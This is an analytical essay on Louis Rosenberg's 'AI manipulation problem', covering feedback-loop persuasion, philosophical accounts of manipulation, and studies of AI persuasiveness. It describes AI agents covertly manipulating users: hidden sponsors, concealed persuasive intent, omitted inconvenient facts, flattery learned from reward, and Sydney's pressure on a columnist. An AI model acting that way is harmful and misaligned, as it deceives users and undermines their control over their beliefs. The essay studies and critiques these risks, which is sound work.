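# Louis Rosenberg's "AI manipulation problem": conversational AI and control over one's own beliefs

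## Louis Rosenberg's warning and how it developed

The AI manipulation problem is Louis Rosenberg's name for a risk of conversational AI agents, software that talks with a person in real time by text, voice or animated figure. Such an agent can try to change what someone believes or buys, watch how the person reacts, and adjust its approach until it succeeds. Rosenberg thinks this could make such agents more persuasive than any advertisement or social media post, and threaten people's control over their own beliefs.

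Rosenberg came to the subject from augmented reality, which adds computer-generated objects to a person's view of the physical world. According to the author's note in his book chapter *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he developed the first interactive augmented reality system in 1992 at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. He founded the virtual reality company Immersion Corporation in 1993, the augmented reality company Outland Research in 2004 and, in 2014, Unanimous AI, which he still runs. He holds a Stanford doctorate and more than 300 patents.

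Rosenberg's laboratory work bears on his later warning, because someone who knows how to make simulated objects seem real has good reason to ask who will be placing them. The work concerned distal attribution, the process by which the brain assigns a sensation to something in the outside world. A hiker who prods the trail with a stick feels pressure in the hand but perceives soft mud at the stick's far end. Rosenberg studied when people perceive virtual objects as real in the same way, and concluded that consistency matters more than visual quality. A lag of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the effect, whereas a dim room seems as real as a bright one.

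### An inventor of conversational advertising

In June 2005 Rosenberg filed a provisional patent application on conversational advertising, followed by the full application in March 2006. *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising* (2006) starts from a sponsor's complaint that viewers skip commercials or leave the room. It proposes an automated agent that chats with the viewer about a product and rewards the viewer's attention with units exchangeable for items such as films or music. The agent can detect nods, frowns and smiles through a camera, and it asks questions to tailor its pitch. For example, it tells a user in Florida about a car's air conditioning and a user in Canada about how the car handles in snow. The stored profile may include political affiliation, medical conditions and temperament, and the system can note which "conversing strategy" engages a particular user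 and use it more often.

That application already contains much of what Rosenberg now calls dangerous, including the practice he would later ask regulators to ban. He cites it in his papers on manipulation. Its claims differ from the later danger because they cover measuring how long users talk, how many questions they ask and how much interest they show, but not whether they come to believe the sponsor's message. The dialogue was also crude by present standards, with scripted segments that branched on answers such as yes or no. The application shows that Rosenberg saw the idea's commercial appeal well before software could carry it out convincingly.

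Rosenberg's current company, Unanimous AI, also sells conversational agents. On 27 August 2026 it launched (Co)agents, which follow a team's live discussion by text, voice or video and join in unprompted with facts or ideas (Unanimous AI, 2026). The company promises that every contribution is visible, attributed and open to challenge. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), including Rosenberg, tested a version of the product in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*. Groups of four or five baseball fans forecast 34 games, half the time with an agent in the chat. They picked 76.4% of winners correctly with the agent and 60.0% without it, but their forecasts of total runs did not improve.

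According to the paper, these agents do not offer opinions that could sway a decision. Yet in the paper's sample exchange, a fact from the agent about a pitcher's recent form slightly shifted the group's forecast, as one would expect of a relevant fact. The product listens to people, chooses when to speak and responds to what they say, much like the agents Rosenberg fears. But it lacks an influence objective, his term for the belief or action that a sponsor wants the agent to bring about in the user. That difference is real, though it lies in the agent's instructions, which users cannot see directly. Attribution lets a team check the facts it hears, but does not show which facts the agent left out.

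### From virtual worlds to wearable devices

Rosenberg says he has warned regulators about AI manipulation since 2016, and his list of *Writings* includes a Futurism article on the theme from April of that year. His present argument took shape in 2022, in a TechCrunch column and two conference papers about the metaverse, then a fashionable name for immersive virtual worlds. Rosenberg writes in a later chapter that this work identified two new kinds of advertising. One is the virtual product placement, an object or event that a sponsor pays to insert into a user's surroundings. For example, a sports fan might see a passer-by wearing a favourite team's jersey and advertising a bar a few blocks ahead, while other people on the same street don't see the passer-by at all. The other is the virtual spokesperson, an AI-driven simulated person who speaks for a third party. The spokesperson mattered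 more to his later argument because it can respond to what the user says.

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, this kind of persuasion no longer required a virtual world. In *The profound danger of conversational AI*, a VentureBeat column of 4 February 2023, Rosenberg argued that large language models had suddenly made natural dialogue a workable means of persuasion on ordinary screens. He called the danger the "manipulation problem" to contrast it with the "control problem", the older worry that people might lose control of a superintelligent machine.

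In the control problem, a machine escapes its makers and pursues its own goals, while in the manipulation problem, the machine obeys its owner, who may be an advertiser, a government or a criminal, and the person talking to it loses control over their own beliefs. Rosenberg based the comparison partly on timing. He cited a survey of more than 700 AI experts, most of whom expected human-level machine intelligence to be at least 30 years away, whereas manipulation needed only technology that already existed. That forecast now looks much too slow, so the argument from timing is much weaker. The distinction still holds, because a machine that persuades people on its owner's behalf could do harm whether or not machines are close to escaping human control.

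A case reported that same month did not fit the distinction well. In Big Think on 16 February 2023, Rosenberg discussed the conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, using the name Sydney, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. When Roose replied that he was married, the chatbot produced counterarguments. No sponsor had asked for this, and Rosenberg guessed that the system was imitating romance novels from its training data. The episode is weak evidence of persuasive power, because Roose came away disturbed, not persuaded. But it does suggest that software can start answering each objection with a new appeal without being told to. On 23 February, Rosenberg wrote about the manipulation problem in Barron's, a financial publication.

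The most cited version of the argument is a short paper, *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), written for a workshop on 28 April at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. In it, Rosenberg used control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, to describe the AI agent as a four-step feedback loop, with the user as the system being controlled. He also introduced into his argument the philosophical term "epistemic agency" for what the user stands to lose, which is control over their own beliefs.

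The paper is five pages long, including references, and contains no experiment. The book chapter and columns do not report any experiment by Rosenberg on manipulation either; his trials have dealt with perception and group forecasting. He describes a mechanism and predicts that it will work very well, but the prediction needs support from other people's data. In his entry on *Conversational Agents* for the XR Guild, an association concerned with ethics in immersive technology, he cites a 2024 debate experiment by researchers in Switzerland as evidence of persuasive power.

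Rosenberg wrote *Privacy Lost* (2023), a three-minute drama, for policymakers who would not read a workshop paper. Minderoo Pictures, the Responsible Metaverse Alliance and the XR Guild backed it. A husband, wife and son sit in a restaurant wearing AI glasses. Each sees a different simulated server, whose looks the system has chosen for that viewer, and the server reads the viewer's face while talking them into ordering more. In *Privacy Lost is a propaganda-style short film about what AR could be*, PhoneArena questioned whether anyone was really under threat when virtual reality still mostly meant games. The film is advocacy, and Rosenberg decided how well its fictional technology works. Still, it makes it easy to grasp his point that people at the same table can receive different pitches without being able to see each other's.

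In *Agents of manipulation*, published in VentureBeat on 17 May 2024, Rosenberg's concern shifted to the AI assistant on the user's own phone. The article appeared in the week that OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model able to respond to tone of voice and facial expression. A personal assistant sees the user's messages and filters the news and opinions that reach the user, so it gathers information about the user and also controls part of what the user learns. Rosenberg expected people to accept this willingly, because anyone who refused would feel at a disadvantage, and he predicted that such assistants would be everywhere by 2030.

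In *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, a VentureBeat column from early 2025, Rosenberg saw the release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, as removing cost as the last obstacle to agents that respond in real time. He also returned to machine intelligence, which he had set aside in his argument two years earlier. Once people believe that AI is smarter than they are on nearly every front, a condition he calls "cognitive supremacy", they may accept its advice without thinking it through, even if it isn't actually smarter. The book chapter, first published in 2025, connects this point to his old field, augmented reality, by placing the trusted adviser in AR glasses, and it lists the advantages such an agent would have over its user.

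In the latest version of his warning, Rosenberg distinguishes tools from mental prosthetics. He does so in a January essay for the report *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Rosenberg, 2026) and in a VentureBeat column about "daily whispers" that was out by 9 March, when TechVerda's *AI's Next Frontier* (2026) summarised it. He describes a tool as something that takes in human effort and produces an amplified result. Steve Jobs's description of the personal computer as a "bicycle of the mind" fits this pattern, since the rider steers. A mental prosthetic, such as a pair of AI glasses or an earbud that sees and hears what the wearer does, also takes in information from the user, but its output goes back into the user's head as advice. Rosenberg says the steering will then be done by some mixture of the wearer, the agent and the company that supplied it.

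The distinction is not clear-cut, since a road map also changes what its user thinks and an artificial leg does not express opinions. By Rosenberg's own account in 2023, a chatbot on a laptop can already close the feedback loop, so the danger does not depend on wearing the device. A wearable adds context, constant presence, and the trust that users develop in an assistant that is useful all day. In the column, he worries that users may not notice when an agent stops assisting them and starts influencing them. That seems to be the stronger point, and it applies to phones as well as glasses.

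### What it means to control a belief

Rosenberg defines epistemic agency as "an individual's control over his or her own personal beliefs". He cares about it for largely political reasons, since citizens who lose this control are easy targets for propaganda. He takes the term from a 2021 essay by the philosophers Gunn and Lynch, *The internet and epistemic agency*, but his definition leaves out their account of responsibility. According to Coeckelbergh's summary in *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025), Gunn and Lynch hold that responsible agents update their beliefs when new evidence comes in and avoid arrogance towards other people. They also grant that the internet can expand epistemic agency by making information easier to find, even while personalization makes it harder to exercise well.

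Coeckelbergh is interested in how people revise beliefs they already hold. He borrows the example of Claire, who grew up among racists, absorbed their view that white people are superior, and later learns that it has no scientific support. A propagandist might use AI to profile her and send her racist material. She may also be stuck in an online bubble where she never hears an opposing view, or keep seeing statistics that link skin colour with success without explaining the causes. She remains free to change her mind in all these cases, but AI makes doing so take more effort than keeping the old belief. Rosenberg's manipulation problem corresponds to the propagandist's use of AI. The bubble and the misleading statistics need no manipulator, so a rule against persuasive agents would not address them.

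People do not seem to choose most of their beliefs. Someone offered a fortune to sincerely believe by this evening that Paris is in Spain could not do it. Philosophers call the view that belief is under voluntary control doxastic voluntarism, and many of them doubt it. If they are right, it is unclear what a manipulative agent would take from people by changing their beliefs.

Coeckelbergh describes his own concept as "medium voluntarist", without trying to settle the general dispute. On this view, what people believe depends partly on their will and partly on their surroundings, and they can at least step back from a belief and reflect on it. That is enough to defend Rosenberg's definition if "control" means the ability to weigh a belief against reasons and revise it when the reasons change. A juror does not decide to find a witness convincing, but can compare the testimony with the phone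 records, ask who paid for the witness's flight, and wait to hear the other side.

On this reading, a conversational agent reduces epistemic agency when it interferes with that work, for instance by concealing its sponsor or by citing facts faster than anyone could check them. An agent that changes someone's mind with good reasons, which the person is free to test, does not reduce it. This reading makes Rosenberg's claim more defensible but harder to prove, because even a large measured shift in belief would not by itself show that anyone had lost control.

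## The feedback loop, and when persuasion becomes manipulation

Rosenberg breaks the AI manipulation problem into four steps. An AI system directs targeted influence at one person, detects that person's reaction, adjusts its tactics in response, and repeats the sequence to achieve its goal. After listing an earlier version of these steps in the 2023 workshop paper, Rosenberg remarked that people usually just call this a conversation. This is a difficulty for him, because if nearly everyone who argues a case follows the four steps, the steps alone cannot explain what is wrong with some of these conversations.

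### A thermostat for people

The textbook example in control theory is home heating. A homeowner sets a target temperature, a thermometer measures the actual one, and a thermostat compares the two, turning the heater on when the house is too cold and off when it is too warm. Rosenberg relabels the diagram of this system to describe AI influence. The target temperature becomes the influence objective, such as getting someone to enter a particular shop and buy a particular product. The thermometer becomes the cameras, microphones and other sensors that register how the person reacts. The AI replaces the thermostat, its words and images replace the heat, and the user replaces the house.

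In the chapter's main example, a man wearing augmented reality glasses sits in a coffeehouse. He is thinking of buying a car, and a sponsor has paid the company behind the glasses for the right to target him. While he looks away, the system adds a photorealistic couple to a nearby table. They make small talk until his gaze changes, he smiles slightly or his pupils contract, showing that he has begun to listen. Then they talk about how happy they are with the car they recently bought. They go on to performance if his attention sharpens when they mention the engine, and they stop praising the sound system if his attention fades. He thinks they are real customers and doesn't know that the system is adjusting their conversation to his facial reactions.

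Most of what is objectionable here comes from disguising an advertisement as a conversation between strangers, not from the feedback loop, though adapting to the man may well make the pitch more effective. If the system measured nothing and showed the same scripted couple to everyone in the coffeehouse, he would still mistake the advertisement for the honest opinion of strangers. If the couple did respond to his gaze, but a sign above their table said "advertisement", he might find this creepy, but he would know what he was listening to.

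The thermostat comparison also breaks down because a thermometer measures the temperature that the thermostat controls, but no instrument measures belief directly. The coffeehouse system measures attention. A man who leans in at the mention of the engine may like what he hears, or he may have read last week that this engine tends to fail. Someone who tells a chatbot "good point" may just want to stop talking. An agent that adjusts its tactics to improve these signals could become very good at getting people to look interested or say they agree, without necessarily changing what they believe.

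This matters less for selling, because the system can observe a purchase. The loop should therefore work better in commerce than on political opinions, where the agent has to guess whether it has succeeded. That is awkward for Rosenberg, who writes in the same chapter that using AI to sell people extras is not a threat to society, and that the serious danger is propaganda.

A thermostat also holds a set point, so the heater switches off when the house reaches, say, 20 degrees. In the 2023 version, Rosenberg has the agent "gradually maximize influence", which gives it no set point at which to stop. A closer model would be what engineers call extremum-seeking control, in which a system keeps searching for the setting with the greatest output. An agent whose task is to sell one car can stop at the sale, but an agent whose task is to make a customer as loyal as possible has no such stopping point.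 The 2026 version, in which the agent works "to optimally achieve" its objective, covers both kinds of task.

### What "adjusting" can mean

Rosenberg's idea of adjustment covers several processes that need different data and can occur separately. The simplest is responding to what the user says, which any conversation requires. Rosenberg's *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation* describes an agent spreading misinformation about a political candidate that works out whether a listener's resistance is factual or emotional and chooses its counterpoint accordingly. This needs only text, and it can happen without a sponsor. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers.

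Reading emotion from the face and voice requires a camera or microphone. Rosenberg expects agents to use tone of voice, pupil dilation, faint changes in facial blood flow, and expressions too brief or subtle for people to notice. A company could switch off this emotion reading and still have a working conversational agent.

A system can also record what worked on a particular user and adjust its approach to her. Over several months, the records might show that she gives way to statistics, emotional appeals, or remarks that play on her insecurities. This tailoring depends on the stored records, so deleting them would end it.

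Finally, developers can train a system on what works across many users. Rosenberg mainly has in mind training on sales tactics and psychology, but a developer could also reward whatever replies led to purchases. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that systems optimized for approval, clicks or watch time may learn manipulative behaviour that their designers never intended. The feedback loop in this case involves the whole customer base. An individual user may talk to a finished product that doesn't analyse faces or keep records, but is persuasive because it was trained on earlier users' responses. A ban on real-time loops might not cover such a product.

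Evidence about one of these processes is of little use for judging the others. For example, an experiment that uses only text cannot show what an agent would gain from watching someone's pupils.

### The advantages of the agent

In the 2026 chapter, Rosenberg lists seven asymmetries between an agent and the person talking to it:

- **Familiarity:** the agent may have a detailed profile of the user, who knows nothing about what lies behind the agent's persona.
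- **Emotional:** the agent can read the user's feelings, while the feelings it displays are made up.
- **Continuity:** the platform learns from every encounter, while the user may think that each new persona is a different entity.
- **Information:** the agent can cite more facts than anyone could check during a conversation.
- **Strategic:** developers can train the agent in sales, negotiation and the use of cognitive biases.
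- **Intelligence:** the agent may come to out-reason and out-plan the user.
- **Authority:** users who believe that the agent is smarter than they are may defer to it.

Several items on this list do not need a feedback loop. A printed brochure can also contain more facts than its reader will check, and a patient listening to a surgeon faces asymmetries of information, authority and perhaps strategy. The list gives reasons to expect that an agent will succeed in changing someone's mind, but it does not establish whether the agent does so fairly.

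### The argument and the salesperson

Rosenberg does not number the steps of his argument, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

1. Conversational agents can carry out the four steps on an individual user.
2. An agent that does this persuades people better than a fixed message would.
3. Because of the asymmetries, it also persuades people better than a human could, and users cannot reliably resist it.
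4. Unless the law stops them, companies, governments and criminals will give such agents influence objectives that serve the sponsor at the user's expense.
5. People whom an agent influences in this way lose control over their own beliefs.
6. Therefore, unless the law intervenes, conversational agents will cause many people to lose control over their own beliefs.

Premise 1 is already true of chatbots that answer objections in text. Experiments can test the claims about persuasive power in premises 2 and 3, and premise 4 is a forecast of how sponsors will behave. Unlike the others, premise 5 links successful influence to a loss of epistemic agency, but people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Rosenberg says much less in defence of this link than about the agent's power.

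Rosenberg raises the objection that human salespeople already do all this. They watch a customer's face, notice hesitation and change their pitch, and few people think this takes away customers' control of their minds. In 2023, he replied that AI will be far more perceptive than a human salesperson, will remember what works on each customer, and will be trained in persuasion. His later entry adds the Swiss debate experiment, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents. The debates were in text, so they don't support the part of his reply about reading faces.

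There is better evidence that software can notice things that salespeople miss. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes an analysis of 11,627 sales calls, more than 94% of which failed. The salespeople tended to overlook early verbal signs that a call would fail, whereas a language model trained to detect failure could predict it quite well after 60 seconds. But these signs were in the customers' words, and the researchers used them to decide when to end the call. Rosenberg's concern is not about ending calls with unwilling customers sooner, although another company could use the same signs to switch tactics.

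Even if Rosenberg is right about perceptiveness, his reply shows only that AI will do more of what salespeople do. A difference of degree can justify a rule. Online poker sites, for example, let players study their opponents' habits but forbid software that advises them during a hand. But someone who accepts skilled human salespeople needs a reason to think that more skill would make the practice wrong, and Rosenberg doesn't really give one.

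A stronger reply is that people facing a used-car salesman know about the profit motive and can walk away, as Lachman (2026) observes in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*. The philosopher Hugh Breakey (2023) explains in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that this awareness matters because people expect a salesperson to present only one side, so they can discount what they hear and look for the rest elsewhere. He adds that it becomes unclear what to expect when the salesperson is also your best friend, since you might think the friendship comes before the job. An AI assistant that has spent all day answering your questions and finding your keys is more like that friend than like a stranger at a dealership.

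People may also behave differently towards a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. These were low-stakes topics, and people may defend their politics more stubbornly. But Rosenberg could use the finding to argue that AI salespeople differ from human ones even if they are no more skilled. The finding also suggests that a label saying "you are talking to an AI" would not remove the difference, since the effect appeared in people who already believed they were.

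The salesperson objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that the feedback loop itself is new or sinister, but it is a much weaker defense of an agent whose users don't realize it is selling something.

### When the loop becomes manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. This is a good start, but it leaves out guilt trips, which may involve no deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several attempts by philosophers at a better account, each of which has trouble with some familiar case.

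On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Taken literally, this excludes nearly everything, since someone being guilt-tripped still thinks about what to do. Broadening it to cover every influence that isn't rational would include dressing up for a job interview. Other philosophers regard manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello and the coffeehouse couple, but not nagging. An account based on pressure explains nagging and emotional blackmail, because both make refusal unpleasant, but it doesn't fit Iago, who didn't rely on pressure.

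The account closest to Rosenberg's examples defines manipulation as covert influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But manipulation can also be open, as when a teenager nags for a new phone. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the practical worry that if manipulation is hidden by definition, exposing it ends it, which could encourage regulators to tell potential victims to be more alert when they should be dealing with the manipulator.

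Klenk proposes indifference as the test for manipulation. An influence is manipulative if someone chose it because it works, rather than to show the other person reasons. The philosopher Claudia Mills made a similar point in 1995, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and that a bad reason may work as well as a good one.

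This account suits software because it does not require an intention to deceive. Klenk gives the example of a web tool that tests several page designs and automatically installs the one that sells most. That design may be deceptive even if the site's owner only wanted more sales and never considered how the design achieved them. Rosenberg's 2023 version of the third step describes this kind of selection, since the agent adjusts its tactics "to increase persuasive impact". In the 2026 version, the agent adjusts "in response to the user's detected reaction", which is harder to distinguish from ordinary attentiveness.

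Suppose a tutor wants a pupil to believe that 0.999… equals 1. She gives an argument, sees a frown, and tries another. She remembers that fractions helped last week, points out that three times 0.333… is three times one third, and keeps going until the pupil agrees. Her teaching has all four steps of the feedback loop and an objective that the pupil did not choose. But she picks each explanation because it might help the pupil see why the claim is true, and if the pupil finds a flaw, she has to answer it. An AI tutor could have the same objective and follow the same steps without trying to help the pupil understand. If its developer rewarded it whenever a pupil said "I get it", it might learn that flattery or persistence produces those words faster than mathematics does.

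A harder case is a fundraising agent that states only true facts. It tells donors how many wells a charity has drilled, what each one costs and how many people drink from it. It has also learned that donors lose interest when they hear that a third of the wells break down within two years, so it never mentions the breakdowns. Such an agent is plausible, since Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a study in which AI models out-persuaded professional canvassers and also got people to give more real money to charity.

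Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". The persuader sincerely believes the conclusion and supports it with true facts, but deliberately withholds another true fact that the listener might count against it. It is manipulation only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Leaving something out for lack of time doesn't count, nor does putting the strongest points first. Donors who know they are talking to the charity's own fundraiser can expect a one-sided case, but they have no such warning if the same agent appears as a neutral guide to charitable giving. Software may not sincerely believe anything, but the charity's staff who deploy it can.

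The shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor is the case closest to Rosenberg's concern. A woman asks it for running shoes. It asks about her knees, her usual routes and her budget, then guides her to a brand that pays the assistant's owner. Suppose the shoes are good and everything it tells her is true. She may be no worse off, but she treated the advice as coming from someone on her side, and she might have looked elsewhere had she known about the payment. Carroll and colleagues identify incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the features used in definitions of AI manipulation. This case has the incentive and the covertness, and it looks like manipulation even though there is no obvious harm.

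Researchers have begun to test agents of this kind. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 233 people on purchases and emotional decisions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw on-screen notices during the conversation that named the agent's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the objective than those of people who saw no notices. Because the notices named tactics and incentives together, the experiment does not show how much naming a sponsor alone would achieve.

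Concealment also doesn't guarantee success. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that eight weeks of hidden political persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. If the hidden sponsor wrongs the shopper, the wrong doesn't depend on whether she buys the shoes.

These cases suggest that Rosenberg needs to add to the loop one of two conditions for manipulation: the system selects messages for their effect without regard to whether they help the person judge well, or it conceals something the person needs in order to weigh them, such as a sponsor or an inconvenient fact. The tutor does neither. The neutral-looking fundraising agent does both, because it learned from donors' reactions what to leave out. The shopping assistant may give only good reasons and still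 hide its sponsor. Klenk objects that either-or definitions don't show what the different forms of manipulation have in common. Here, both conditions interfere with a person's ability to test a belief against reasons.

This addition makes premise 5 plausible but requires a stronger premise 4. Rosenberg must now show that sponsors will deploy agents that hide things or disregard good reasons, not just agents that adapt.

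It may be hard to tell which kind of agent one is dealing with. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation, so a transcript may not settle the matter. He suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. An auditor could ask the shopping assistant for running shoes with and without the sponsor's instruction, and see which brands and drawbacks it leaves out when the instruction is present. This works for an instruction, which the auditor can delete, but much less well for a habit the model acquired by training on millions of past sales.

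## What experiments show about each step of the argument

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same plan. People rate how far they agree with a statement, chat about it for a few minutes with an AI agent or another person, and then rate it again. Researchers compare the change in their ratings with the change in a control group that chatted about something unrelated. This design works well for testing Rosenberg's claims about the agent's power, but less well for testing his claim that people lose control over their beliefs.

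### AI against skilled persuaders

The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants discussed British policy questions with either an AI model or a human, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. The AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people recruited online by 8.2.

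In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased giving by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results support Rosenberg's claim that AI can out-persuade people, at least in text. Canvassers who have to type cannot use their voice or facial expressions, and the experiments did not include experienced salespeople. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's advantage may not extend to humans whom the listener already knows and trusts. But trust could also favour Rosenberg's argument, since he is worried about an assistant that has earned its user's trust over months.

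The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

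A daily assistant could renew the effect each time it fades, but the gains may not accumulate, since eight weeks of hidden persuasion achieved little in Kalla's study.

### Is adaptation what makes AI persuasive?

Rosenberg attributes the agent's power mainly to the feedback loop, but the experiments with debaters suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the AI writes more and faster than people do. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers first let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still led by 4.1 percentage points. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

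The slowed-down AI could still read and answer each objection, so it should have kept some of its lead if that lead came mainly from its skill at responding to the listener. The slowdown cut the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The slowdown also changed the length and pace of the replies, so it does not isolate the effect of the claims, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

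This partly supports Rosenberg's argument, since he counts command of facts among the agent's advantages. But that advantage does not depend on sensing how the listener reacts.

Comparing a conversation with a fixed message tests adaptation more directly. In the *Levers* project, which involved 76,977 people and 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word argument and others chat with the model that wrote it. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 3.60 with GPT-4.5, relative gains of 41% and 52%. Some of this difference is probably because the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had room for many more claims than a 200-word message.

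Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from conversation. They gave about 3,700 Americans a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation with GPT-4. All four moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. They used much the same core arguments, which may explain the difference from the *Levers* result. If conversation helps mainly by presenting more arguments, a conversation that repeats the same ones should add little.

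Personalization, or fitting a message to data about the individual, also added little in the *Levers* project. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or trained them on data that also included age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

The best-known evidence on the other side is the Swiss debate experiment that Rosenberg cites, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 that had this information than with a human who lacked it. Excluding ties,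 GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time.

The original paper also concluded that GPT-4 did better with personal data than without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage is large, at 48.7% higher odds, but the plausible range runs from a slight disadvantage to more than double the odds. The experiment therefore neither establishes nor rules out a benefit from personalization. It does show that the amount of text cannot fully explain GPT-4's persuasiveness, because GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences per stage and its human opponents wrote more.

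Studies of single written messages disagree too. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that GPT-4's tailored political messages had no advantage over its generic ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages matched to personality, political views or moral values worked better, in marketing and health as well as politics. Perhaps a person's personality is more useful to a persuader than their age or party, or perhaps tailoring works better for products than for political issues on which people have already heard the arguments.

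Another part of the *Levers* project comes closest to Rosenberg's optimizing loop. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the agent drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points for open-source models, but by only 0.63 for models already refined by leading developers. The refined models may have produced drafts too similar for the choice to matter much.

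The open-source agents made only about one extra claim per conversation when they chose replies this way. At the project's average of 0.30 percentage points per claim, the extra claim would explain roughly a seventh of the gain, so the selection seems to have improved something besides the number of claims. This is the best support for Rosenberg's mechanism, although the agents relied on predictions from the text and did not measure the listener's belief between turns.

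Getting people to act may require different methods from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. An agent told to supply facts about the issue did worst, at 16.2 points, though the same instruction was among the best for changing attitudes. An agent that could choose and combine several tactics during the conversation did best, at 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single tactic. That small margin may be due as much to the wider choice of tactics as to the freedom to adjust them.

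The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Someone who signs a petition they already agree with has not lost control over a belief, even if the agent succeeded in getting them to sign.

### Recommendations with a hidden sponsor

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a close counterpart to the shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue, which they would receive after the study. One in five books was randomly designated as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. The researchers varied how the system promoted the sponsored books and later asked participants which books they thought it had favoured.

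| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search results with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

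About 22 of every 100 shoppers using the search page chose a sponsored book, compared with 61 of every 100 using the persuading chatbot. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot also had an influence objective. The study did not test a search page with equally persuasive sales copy, so it does not show how much of the effect came from dialogue rather than salesmanship.

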